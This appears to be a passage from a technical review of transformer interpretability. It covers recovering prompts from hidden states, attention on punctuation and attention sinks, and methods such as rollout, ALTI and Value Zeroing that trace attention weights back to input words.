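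Collisions seem not to happen with prompts that people type. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code and compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states, counting a pair as a collision if the two states were less than 0.000001 apart. They found none in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, compared more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma3-1B, and again found no collision.

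Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits produced no collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves and found no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also found that the hardest pairs of prompts moved closer together as the texts grew longer.

### Recovering a prompt from its states

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the states at all its positions in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then recovers each later token the same way, using the tokens already found. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V items, this takes at most T × V trials, and the algorithm uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token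 from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

This perfect score doesn't mean that each state mostly represents its own token. At position t, the algorithm already has all the earlier tokens and only has to find which next token produces this exact state. It would work just as well if that token accounted for only a thousandth of the state, provided the difference it made exceeded the rounding error.

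In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) adjusted a free vector in place of each unknown token until GPT-2 Small's last-layer state matched the given one, then looked for the nearest real token. They completely recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidates to check. SIPIT was faster and more accurate on the same prompts.

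Their errors fell mostly on commas and on words like "the", "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embedding table, where frequent function words are crowded together, so a tiny error in the free vector is enough to select the wrong one. On this explanation, the errors don't show that the states at these words hold less information about them.

Once the procedure chose a wrong token, it could no longer reproduce the states that followed. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. The later states evidently depended on the earlier token, though perhaps only very slightly, because a correct recovery matches to within floating-point error and even a slight dependence would produce a visible mismatch.

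Both methods need the state at every position. Recovering a prompt from its last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing it to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do it approximately. The network converts one state into several input vectors for a second language model, which writes out a text. This method recovered about half the words in Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens. Performance fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues paired the states with unrelated passages as a control, so the second model was not just guessing typical Wikipedia sentences.

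| Length of passage | Overlap with the original (ROUGE-1) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | about 0.60 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| 64 tokens | about 0.36 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| 128 and 256 tokens | 0.30 | Llama-3.2-3B |

ROUGE-1 measures shared words regardless of order, and 1 is a perfect score. The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the wording. For example, a heading about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about the 80th. The theorem implies that the state contains the number 37, but not that a trained network or the model's own later layers can recover it.

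### What recovery cannot show

Brunner and colleagues' definition of an identifiable state allows any function that recovers the token, not just the linear map they tried on BERT. In a text generator that makes the definition nearly empty. If the state at position t differs for every possible text up to t, then some function g returns the whole text:

g(h_t) = (x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

Under the theorem's conditions, the hidden state at position t determines every input token up to t. The state at the 500th token therefore identifies the first token just as surely as it identifies the 500th. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the reason can't be that the information is missing. That is right under those conditions, but it applies equally to every earlier token, so it is no reason to label the position with its own token.

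If the function is restricted to a linear probe, it might recover the current token but not the previous one, which would be evidence that the state belongs more to the current token. This comparison requires training the same kind of probe for both tokens, as Feucht and colleagues did. Their results don't always favour the current token. At single-token names, their probes recovered the previous token at rates near 100%, perhaps partly because the test sentences followed short templates that made that token easy to predict.

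Even if the current token were clearly the easiest to identify from a hidden state, that would not determine how much of the attention weight on that state belongs to it. In the earlier three-token example, the third state was 0.1 x_1 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.6 x_3. Reversing the coefficients gives 0.6 x_1 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.1 x_3. With typical embeddings, each version produces a different state for every choice of three tokens, so either one determines the whole text. But an attention weight of 0.8 on that state puts 0.48 on the third token in the first version and 0.08 in the second.

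## Commas and full stops that carry the meaning of earlier text

A comma gives almost no evidence of whether a review is good or bad, so a large attention weight on a comma is less ambiguous than one on "terrible", which may reflect the word itself or the context mixed into its hidden state. Recurrent classifiers and language models often put a lot of attention on punctuation. In some models, the hidden states at punctuation marks summarize the preceding text, and the output depends on that summary. In others, attending to a separator seems to be a way for a head to contribute nothing.

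### Recurrent classifiers that attend to punctuation

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, trained classifiers with attention over the states of a one-directional LSTM. They grouped words by part of speech and added up the attention each group received. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. They suggest that each state may summarize the whole text rather than represent the word at its position.

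Their evidence for this is that the states in one text resemble each other. They measured the resemblance by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state:

conicity = (1/n) Σ_i cos(h_i, h̄), where h̄ = (1/n) Σ_j h_j

A conicity of 1 means that all states point in the same direction. In the ordinary LSTM, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, well above the values for vectors with random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues then trained a second model, the Diversity LSTM, whose loss included a penalty on conicity.

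| | Yelp | Amazon | Quora question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, share of tokens | 11.0% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| Punctuation, share of attention, ordinary LSTM | 28.6% | 34.0% | 23.0% |
| Punctuation, share of attention, Diversity LSTM | 3.1% | 13.8% | 3.4% |
| Conicity, random directions | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Conicity, ordinary LSTM | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Conicity, Diversity LSTM | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
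| Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | 95.6% | 93.7% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | 95.4% | 92.9% | 78.4% |

High conicity alone doesn't show that the states are summaries. Suppose each state is the sum of two vectors, one that is the same for every word in every text and one that depends only on the state's own word. If all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the conicity in a long text is about 0.71, although no state contains anything from another word.

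The Diversity LSTM is better evidence. Its penalty made the states differ, and attention then moved away from punctuation. A constant shared by all states can't easily explain that shift, because it would give a classifier no reason to prefer commas. Much of the attention went to words that plausibly matter, with adjectives receiving a relative increase of 49% across the four sentiment datasets. Attention also agreed better with gradients, and the average Pearson correlation on Yelp rose from 0.55 to 0.79. Decisions flipped after fewer erasures than in the ordinary LSTM, where they flipped as late as in Serrano and Smith's recurrent models.

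Mohankumar and colleagues did not test what the states at punctuation contained, so the penalty might still have moved attention for some other reason. Some punctuation is also informative in itself. An exclamation mark is some evidence of strong feeling, which may partly explain why punctuation kept 13.8% of the attention on Amazon.

### Changing what a comma holds

A direct test changes the hidden state at a comma while leaving the comma in place. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The prompts said that one person loves parties, another hates them, and both were invited to a gala. They ended with "John feels very", and the model could favor either "excited" or "nervous" as the next word.

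Some heads important to the answer attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties," and less to the words in the phrase. This remained true when Tigges and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of its value vector, so the heads were not just attending to commas whose value vectors were close to zero.

They then used activation patching, which takes three steps.

1. Run the model on one prompt and store its internal vectors.
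2. Run it on a second prompt of the same length in which the sentiment is reversed, such as "loves" in place of "hates".
3. Replace chosen vectors in one run with those from the other, and measure how the output changes.

Patching the comma's whole state would change its key as well as its value. The heads might then stop attending to it, and the output would reflect both the new contents and the new attention weights. Tigges and colleagues therefore froze the attention weights and patched only the value vectors. The table shows the change in the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. A fall of 100% would make the two scores equal.

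| Value vectors patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase only, comma left as it was | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered as much as all the words before them. With the weights frozen, the effect of the commas and the effect of those words add up to the total effect. Shading this prompt by attention would darken the comma, correctly showing that the position mattered, but it wouldn't show that the information there came from "hates".

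The relative importance of the full stops and the phrases before them changes with distance. Tigges and colleagues ended each statement with a full stop and inserted irrelevant sentences, such as ones about a red hat, before the story continued. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
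|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The ratio would rise if the full stops became more important or if the phrases became less important, and the published figures don't separate the two. The ratio also depends on the wording, since the earlier prompts with commas give 37/38, or 0.97. Twenty-two tokens is a short distance, so it is unclear whether the trend continues over pages of text.

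Some heads also copied the stored sentiment to the second mention of "John" and to "feels", and later heads used the hidden states at those positions. In GPT-2 small, the word "movie" near the end of a prompt had the same role. Tigges and colleagues call this pattern the summarization motif. It is easiest to notice at commas because readers don't expect a comma to matter, but heavy attention on "John" might mislead them more, since a name seems like a sensible thing to attend to.

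"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tests ordinary text using film reviews from SST that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. The paper had already identified a sentiment direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which positive and negative texts differ. Removing only that component of the states at every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it at the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions at every position changed the results by less than 1%.

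Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect ran through the commas, because removing the direction there lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 47% of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere. The share is about a quarter when measured by logit difference, which fell by 18% when they removed the direction at commas and by 71% when they removed it everywhere. Both shares are large for tokens that need not be next to the words expressing the opinion. When they replaced the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector, accuracy fell by a similar 19 points, so most of what the commas contributed to this task was sentiment.

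### Models that rely on punctuation less

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that reliance on the states at punctuation marks differs greatly between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. One layer at a time, they set to zero either the states at full stops and question marks or all the other states. The punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

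The GPT-2 result depends largely on the question mark, which alone was enough in the last five layers. But the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where a text generator has to gather what it needs for the answer anyway. The full stops are better evidence of whether punctuation summarizes earlier text. Chauhan and colleagues took the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice", replaced it with the one after "Ben is purple" from another prompt, and asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, answers followed the transplanted state a little over 20% of the time in most layers but about 60% of the time at layer 4. At the same layer, transplanting the whole first sentence without its full stop became much less effective, as if the information had just moved to the full stop. In Gemma, transplanting a full stop had little effect at any layer.

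These experiments didn't freeze the attention weights, so the null result for Gemma could be because the full stop held no summary or because its new state received less attention. Chauhan and colleagues also used small fine-tuned models, and larger ones could give different results.

A model can learn to rely on separators if its training leaves no alternative. *SepLLM* (2024) lets each token attend only to its near neighbours, the first tokens of the text and the separators, so any information from an earlier segment has to pass through the separator at that segment's end.

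### Rebuilding a sentence from its full stop

Another way to look for summaries is to try to recover the earlier text from the hidden state at a single position. The inversion results for text generators imply that nearly any state determines the whole preceding text in principle, so this test compares how easily a trained decoder can recover that text from the states at different kinds of token.

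Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined a token's states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the language model to write out the text before that token. They scored each token by

C_i = −log P(x_1, …, x_{i−1} | e_i)

where e_i is the combined vector, so a low score means an easy reconstruction. On Wikipedia text, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, and nouns were among the hardest. This fits the finding in transformers that the states of low-information words vary more with their context. A noun's state has to represent the noun, which may leave less room for the rest of the sentence. Some of the difference could also come from the text being reconstructed, because the word before "the" is often an easily guessed preposition.

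In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. For each layer they studied, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text before a full stop from the full stop's hidden state, and they counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was correct and in the right position. For short sentences like "The spy helped the poet." the decoders were always correct, even after the first layer. They were typically correct more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than half the time for longer sentences with varied grammar. These tasks are easier than reconstructing ordinary prose because the vocabularies were small, with 80 occupations and 16 verbs in the short sentences.

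McCoy and colleagues also replaced the full stop's state with a sum of terms, each combining a word with its position in the sentence. The decoders still worked, and on longer sentences they worked better than with the real states. So the state at a full stop is close to a mixture of the whole sentence that preserves word order, like a row of the mixing matrix M that covered every word. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, a newly trained decoder can't show that the language model uses this information.

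Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation and common function words from the input to try to show that models use them. Without punctuation, the accuracy of four models fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Deleting function words lowered accuracy further in most cases, by 3.0 to 8.6 points over the two tests. Accuracy also fell when GPT-4o chose which of these tokens to delete, under instructions to keep the meaning intact.

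Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the loss as consistent, though Llama-3-8B did no worse on BABILong without articles (0.389 against 0.388). The larger problem is that text without commas or function words is unlike anything in training and harder to parse, so accuracy could fall even if those positions stored nothing. Deleting the same number of other words would have been a useful comparison, but the experiment didn't include it. Patching the commas, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the text stays grammatical.

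### Attending to a separator to do nothing

An attention head must attend to some position even when it has no useful information to add. It can then put its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, much as the translation models attended to the end-of-sentence marker.

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined attention to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, although a typical input had two of them among 128 tokens. Clark and colleagues first considered whether the separator might collect information about its text for other heads to read. If it did, heads computing the separator's own state should attend broadly over the text, but they put over 90% of their weight on the separators.

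Clark and colleagues found that some heads with a clear function attended to the separator token when that function didn't apply. In one head, the direct object of a verb attended to the verb, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention weight on separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions. The deepest heads also attended heavily to full stops and commas, which Clark and colleagues note are among the most frequent tokens.

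Different sets of attention weights can produce the same weighted sum of value vectors. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) removed the part of the weights that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT models fine-tuned on five tasks, separators no longer dominated in four of the tasks. Punctuation also received less weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns received more.

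This result is consistent with the do-nothing reading, but also with a separator that perfectly summarizes other words. Suppose a head puts all its weight on a separator whose value vector is the average of the value vectors of two words. The weights on the two words and the separator are then (0, 0, 1), but the method returns (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which gives the same sum. The separator loses two thirds of its weight because its contents duplicate those of the words. Vector lengths are better evidence. Sun and Marasović cite Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on BERT, in which separators and punctuation contributed little despite their large weights.

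Later work uses the term "attention sink" for a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers have confirmed that sinks have small value vectors in BERT, LLaMA, OLMo and vision models, but that nobody has explained how training shrinks them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model should act only when a trigger appears. It proves that, to solve this task almost perfectly, a model with one softmax attention layer must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink whenever there is no trigger. It also shows a head in a real language model that attends to many different positions in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text.

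Some evidence suggests that sinks are not passive. *Contribution Weights* finds that their value vectors tend to point away from those of meaningful words, so attending to a sink cancels some of the combined effect of many small attention weights. On this account, the head is suppressing noise rather than passing on a summary.

The first token in a text generator is the clearest case for the do-nothing reading because it has no earlier text to summarize. A comma in the middle of a page could be either a sink or a summary, and knowing that the token is a comma doesn't tell us which. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, the state at the first line break has a norm hundreds of times the median, as is typical of a sink, while the states at later line breaks have ordinary norms.

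### Telling a sink from a summary

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) observes that we would see the same measurements whether a position is empty or temporarily holds information, so more attention maps won't distinguish the two readings. Replacing the contents of the state with those from a different text, while holding the weights fixed, can distinguish them.

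| What the heavily weighted state supplies | Value set to zero | Value replaced by one from a different text |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Little change | Little change |
| The same vector in every text | Output changes | Little change |
| A summary of the earlier text | Output changes | Output moves towards the other text's answer |

The outcome in the middle row is a real possibility. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on vision transformers, which attend over image patches instead of words. For one group of sinks, zeroing the value or replacing it with one from another image had little effect, but inserting an ordinary patch's value had a greater effect. For a second group, zeroing had a large effect, while a value from another image did much less harm than an ordinary patch's value. This second group added something the model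 needed, but it was largely the same for every image. A researcher who only zeroed these sinks could have mistaken what they added for a summary of the image.

By this standard, the commas in Tigges and colleagues' party stories held summaries, because patching in values from a text with the opposite sentiment shifted the answer while the weights were frozen. The film reviews support the same conclusion. An average comma vector keeps what all commas share, so the 19-point loss must come from what differed between them. The separators in BERT look like the first row, though the evidence comes from weights, gradients and vector lengths rather than swapped contents.

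Mohankumar and colleagues' classifiers have not had this test either, but the do-nothing reading fits them poorly. A transformer head can add nothing without losing the earlier state, because the residual connection carries that state forward. These classifiers have no such bypass, so everything each one uses for its decision must pass through one weighted sum.

Both kinds of sink can occur in the same network. In one large vision model, Fesser and colleagues found sinks with very short value vectors mainly in the early and middle layers, and sinks with normal-length value vectors mainly in the deeper layers. They also trained a model with a gate that lets a head switch off its output, which removes the need for an empty position. Do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks of the second kind rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If gates have the same effect in language models, the attention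 that remains on commas and full stops in gated models is less likely to come from do-nothing sinks.

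## Tracing position weights back to the input words

Attention weights are weights on hidden states, but we could convert them into weights on input words if we knew how much of each state came from each word. In the three-token example from the first section, this took one multiplication by the mixing matrix M. We can't read M directly from a trained transformer, so researchers estimate it from the attention weights of earlier layers or from the vectors themselves. The better estimates predict the effect of removing a word more accurately than attention weights do. But transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and different ways of dividing their output among the words give different results.

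### Right about states, wrong about words

Pascual and colleagues make the best case for keeping attention maps. An attention head only computes weighted sums of vectors made from the hidden states it receives, so its weights correctly describe how it combines those states. On this view, "this head attends mostly to the next position" can be a true and useful statement about BERT, and only claims about the input words need correction.

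The size of that correction was measured with Hidden Token Attribution, the gradient-based measure of contributions, on 1,800 texts of at most 64 tokens. In most heads, the attention weights correlate above 0.85 with the contributions of the states entering the head. Their correlation with the contributions of the input tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

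The high correlation with the states follows largely from the formula. A head's output is Σ_j α_j W h_j, where the matrix W is the same for every position. If the weights stay fixed, the output responds to a change in h_j at the rate α_j W, so state j's share of the total contribution is exactly α_j. This holds even for a state whose value vector is close to zero, so the local claim still needs the qualification about vector lengths from the translation experiments.

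The paper's clearest example of a wrong conclusion is about direction. In BERT's early layers, heads attend mostly to earlier positions, and in the later layers mostly to later ones. After layer 4, however, the contributions of the input words are spread far more evenly over both sides than the attention weights are. The states at later positions already contain information from earlier words, so it would be wrong to infer from the weights that the later layers mostly collect information about the words to come.

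Claims about whole sentences can stay correct through more layers of mixing than claims about single words. Some heads attended only within one of the two sentences in the input, and up to layer 4, the contributions of the input words stayed within that sentence too. In those layers, shading the whole sentence would have been correct even where shading single words was not.

Heads that attended mainly to the separators drew on words from all over the text, which Pascual and colleagues interpret as BERT storing general context in the separators. But the contributions are shares that add up to 1 even if a head's output is negligible, so they can't show whether these heads use that context or, as other evidence suggests, attend to separators to do nothing.

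### Multiplying the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed estimating M from attention weights alone, a method they call attention rollout. Let W_l be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads, with one row for each position that attends. If we ignore the value transformation, the residual connection turns the states H_{l−1} into

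H_l = H_{l−1} + W_l H_{l−1} = (I + W_l) H_{l−1}

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + W_l sums to 2, so we divide by 2 to get proportions, then multiply the layers:

A_l = ½ I + ½ W_l

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

Row i of R gives the estimated share of each input token in the final state at position i. Each path from a token to that state contributes the product of the weights along it, and the token's entry is the sum of these products.

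An example model has two layers and three tokens. In layer 1, positions one and two both have the weights (0.8, 0.2, 0), and position three has (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Averaging with the identity matrix turns these rows into (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In layer 2, position three has the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0), which the same averaging turns into (0.1, 0.4, 0.5).

| Final state at position 3 | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
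|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Through position 2 (0.4) | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Through position 3 (0.5) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The last layer gives position two four times the weight of position one, but rollout gives tokens one and two equal shares because the first layer mixed a lot of token one into position two. Token three has the largest share, which comes entirely through the residual connection because the last layer gives position three no weight.

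Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from each token to the final state. In the example, this gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The values don't sum to 1 because the method computes each token's flow separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. To measure importance, they replaced each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average rank correlation, over 2,000 sentences, between this measure and the weights of the marker whose final state the classifier uses.

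| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout is much better than attention weights in the upper layers, where the states are mixed. But the plain weights of the first layer, which runs over single tokens, do about as well as all six layers of rollout. In the first layer, rollout halves all the marker's weights and then adds a half to its weight on itself, so the order of the other tokens can't change. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column therefore comes entirely from the marker's change in rank, which means a single token can greatly affect these correlations.

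Rollout hardly helped on DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What rollout assumes

Abnar and Zuidema caution that they make many simplifying assumptions. Rollout assumes that the residual connection contributes exactly half of every state. It ignores the value vectors, so a large weight counts in full even when its value vector is short. It also leaves out the feed-forward steps and the rescaling between steps, and it weights every head equally.

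The equal split matters a lot when there are many layers. Over twelve layers, the path that stays at one position through the residual connections alone keeps only (½)¹², or 0.02%, of the original vector. Using an exact sum for BERT, Mickus and colleagues put the input vector's importance in the last layer at 4.5%. Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention's contribution in BERT at 18.8%. If attention supplied about that much, a fifth of each state, in the two-layer example, the shares would be 0.10, 0.17 and 0.74 instead of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so token two would count for clearly more than token one.

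In text generators, the equal split produces a systematic error. The mask lets the first position draw only on itself, so every multiplication moves more of the total onto the first token and nothing moves back. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested this on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They replaced the fixed half with a share λ measured separately in each layer. If H is the state before the attention step and U is what attention adds,

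λ = (‖H + U‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖H‖) / (2‖H + U‖)

and the layer's matrix becomes (1 − λ)I + λW. They then compared the result with the average influence of each position on the prediction, measured by gradients. With the fixed half, rollout put its total an average of 60% of the text's length away from where the gradients put it. With the measured shares, the distance was 9%.

This is strong evidence against the fixed half, but only weak evidence that the corrected rollout finds the right words. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared averages over many texts, so they tested positions such as "near the beginning", not particular words. They even removed all word content from the attention scores for half of the models, and took the value vectors into account for the others.

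Multiplying many layers can also make all the rows of R alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows:

κ(R) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

When κ is close to 0, attention weights hardly affect the tokens' shares, as we saw for a mixing matrix with equal rows. In transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, κ fell with depth. The actual hidden states may not have become alike to the same degree, because R leaves out much of the computation. Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout to study how attention passes information along, but don't treat it as a faithful account of a prediction.

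### Scoring the vectors in each layer

The next methods keep the multiplication but replace the attention weights with better scores for each layer. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from an exact sum. With the attention weights and the rescaling factor held at their actual values, the output of a layer's attention step at position i is

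y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constant

where x_j is the state entering the layer at position j, and T_i(x_j) is everything it adds, including the residual copy when j = i. Their method, ALTI, scores each of these vectors by how close it comes to the whole:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_k)‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Multiplying the tables of c_ij across layers gives each input token's share, as in rollout.

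Suppose three states add the vectors (1, 3), (1, −3) and (2, 0), which sum to (4, 0). Measured by ordinary length, the third vector gets the smallest share, 24%, even though the second components of the other two cancel out. ALTI gives the third vector the entire share because each of the other two is farther from (4, 0) than the zero vector is. This avoids counting the components that cancel, but it also ignores the half of the sum that the first two vectors supply together.

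ALTI did well when Ferrando and colleagues removed the words it ranked highest. The table shows the average fall in the probability of BERT's chosen class after removing up to half the tokens, so a larger number is better. GlobEnc multiplies vector lengths across layers and includes the residual connection and rescaling.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
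| Globenc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

ALTI was also the best, or tied for best, when Ferrando and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Much of the gain comes from the choice of layer score. Multiplying vector lengths through the layers in the same way gave a fall of 0.134 on SST-2, compared with 0.300 for a version of ALTI that also used ordinary length to measure distance.

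ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward steps and the classifier applied to the final state. Its scores for a text would be the same if the classifier predicted topic instead of sentiment.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing, which brings in the feed-forward step by running the whole layer again. To see how much position i depends on position j, it sets the value vector at j to zero in every head and leaves the keys, queries and attention weights as they were. If h_i is the state that normally leaves the layer and h_i^(−j) is the recomputed one, the score is the cosine distance between them:

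C_ij = 1 − cos(h_i, h_i^(−j))

Changing only the value keeps the attention weights from shifting, as in the experiments on commas.

The test used sentences in which one cue word determines the right form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [hidden] not disgust Anne", "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Within single layers of BERT, raw attention weights identified the cue word less well than random scores, while Value Zeroing did best. The researchers then multiplied each kind of score through the layers and computed the rank correlation between the resulting scores and the effect of blanking out each input word.

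| Score, multiplied through the layers | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation, though 0.31 is still weak. Only one word in each sentence really matters, so some of the shortfall is probably noise in the ranking of the other words. The first row also shows that Abnar and Zuidema's good results for rollout on verb agreement don't carry over to BERT on a similar task.

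In Value Zeroing, C_ii understates how much of the new state at position i comes from the old one, because setting the value vector at i to zero leaves the residual copy of the old state untouched. This was deliberate, since the copy already contains context from earlier layers and the aim was to measure the mixing in one layer. But it is a drawback for tracing position weights back to words, which requires knowing how much of each state stays in place as well as how much moves.

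### One vector for every input word

ALTI and Value Zeroing reduce each layer to a table of numbers, so a word's share can't reflect what later layers do with the direction of its vector. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid this by carrying a separate vector for each input word through the network. They write the state at position i after layer l as

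h_i^l = Σ_k h_{i,k}^l + b_i^l

where h_{i,k}^l is the part that belongs to input token k, and b_i^l collects constants that belong to no token.

1. At the start, the part for token i at its own position is its input vector, and all other parts are zero.
2. In an attention step, each head adds up the parts for each token separately, using the model's actual attention weights.
3. In a rescaling step, every part is divided by the same number, the spread of the full state.
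4. In a feed-forward step, a straight line replaces each neuron's activation function. The line touches the function at the neuron's actual input, so it gives the right output there, and each part gets the slope multiplied by its own input.

The parts always add up to the model's real state, whatever the depth. To score token k, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the final scores for the next word and record how much the log probability of that word falls:

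ΔLP = log₂ P(next word) − log₂ P(next word without the part for k)

In the 125-million-parameter OPT language model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights. The correlation was lower above layer 1, which Oh and Schuler attribute to mixing. The measure correlated somewhat more strongly with gradient norms, which also take the whole network into account.

The decomposition is exact in that nothing is left over, but exactness doesn't make it the only correct division. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If it receives +3 from "good" and −2 from "not", there is an output of 1 to divide between the two words. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also carries one vector per token through the network, but it divides each neuron's output in proportion to the exponentials of the inputs.

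| Way of dividing the output | "good" | "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Oh and Schuler) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Exponentials (Hong and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change when one input is removed | 1 | −2 | −1 |

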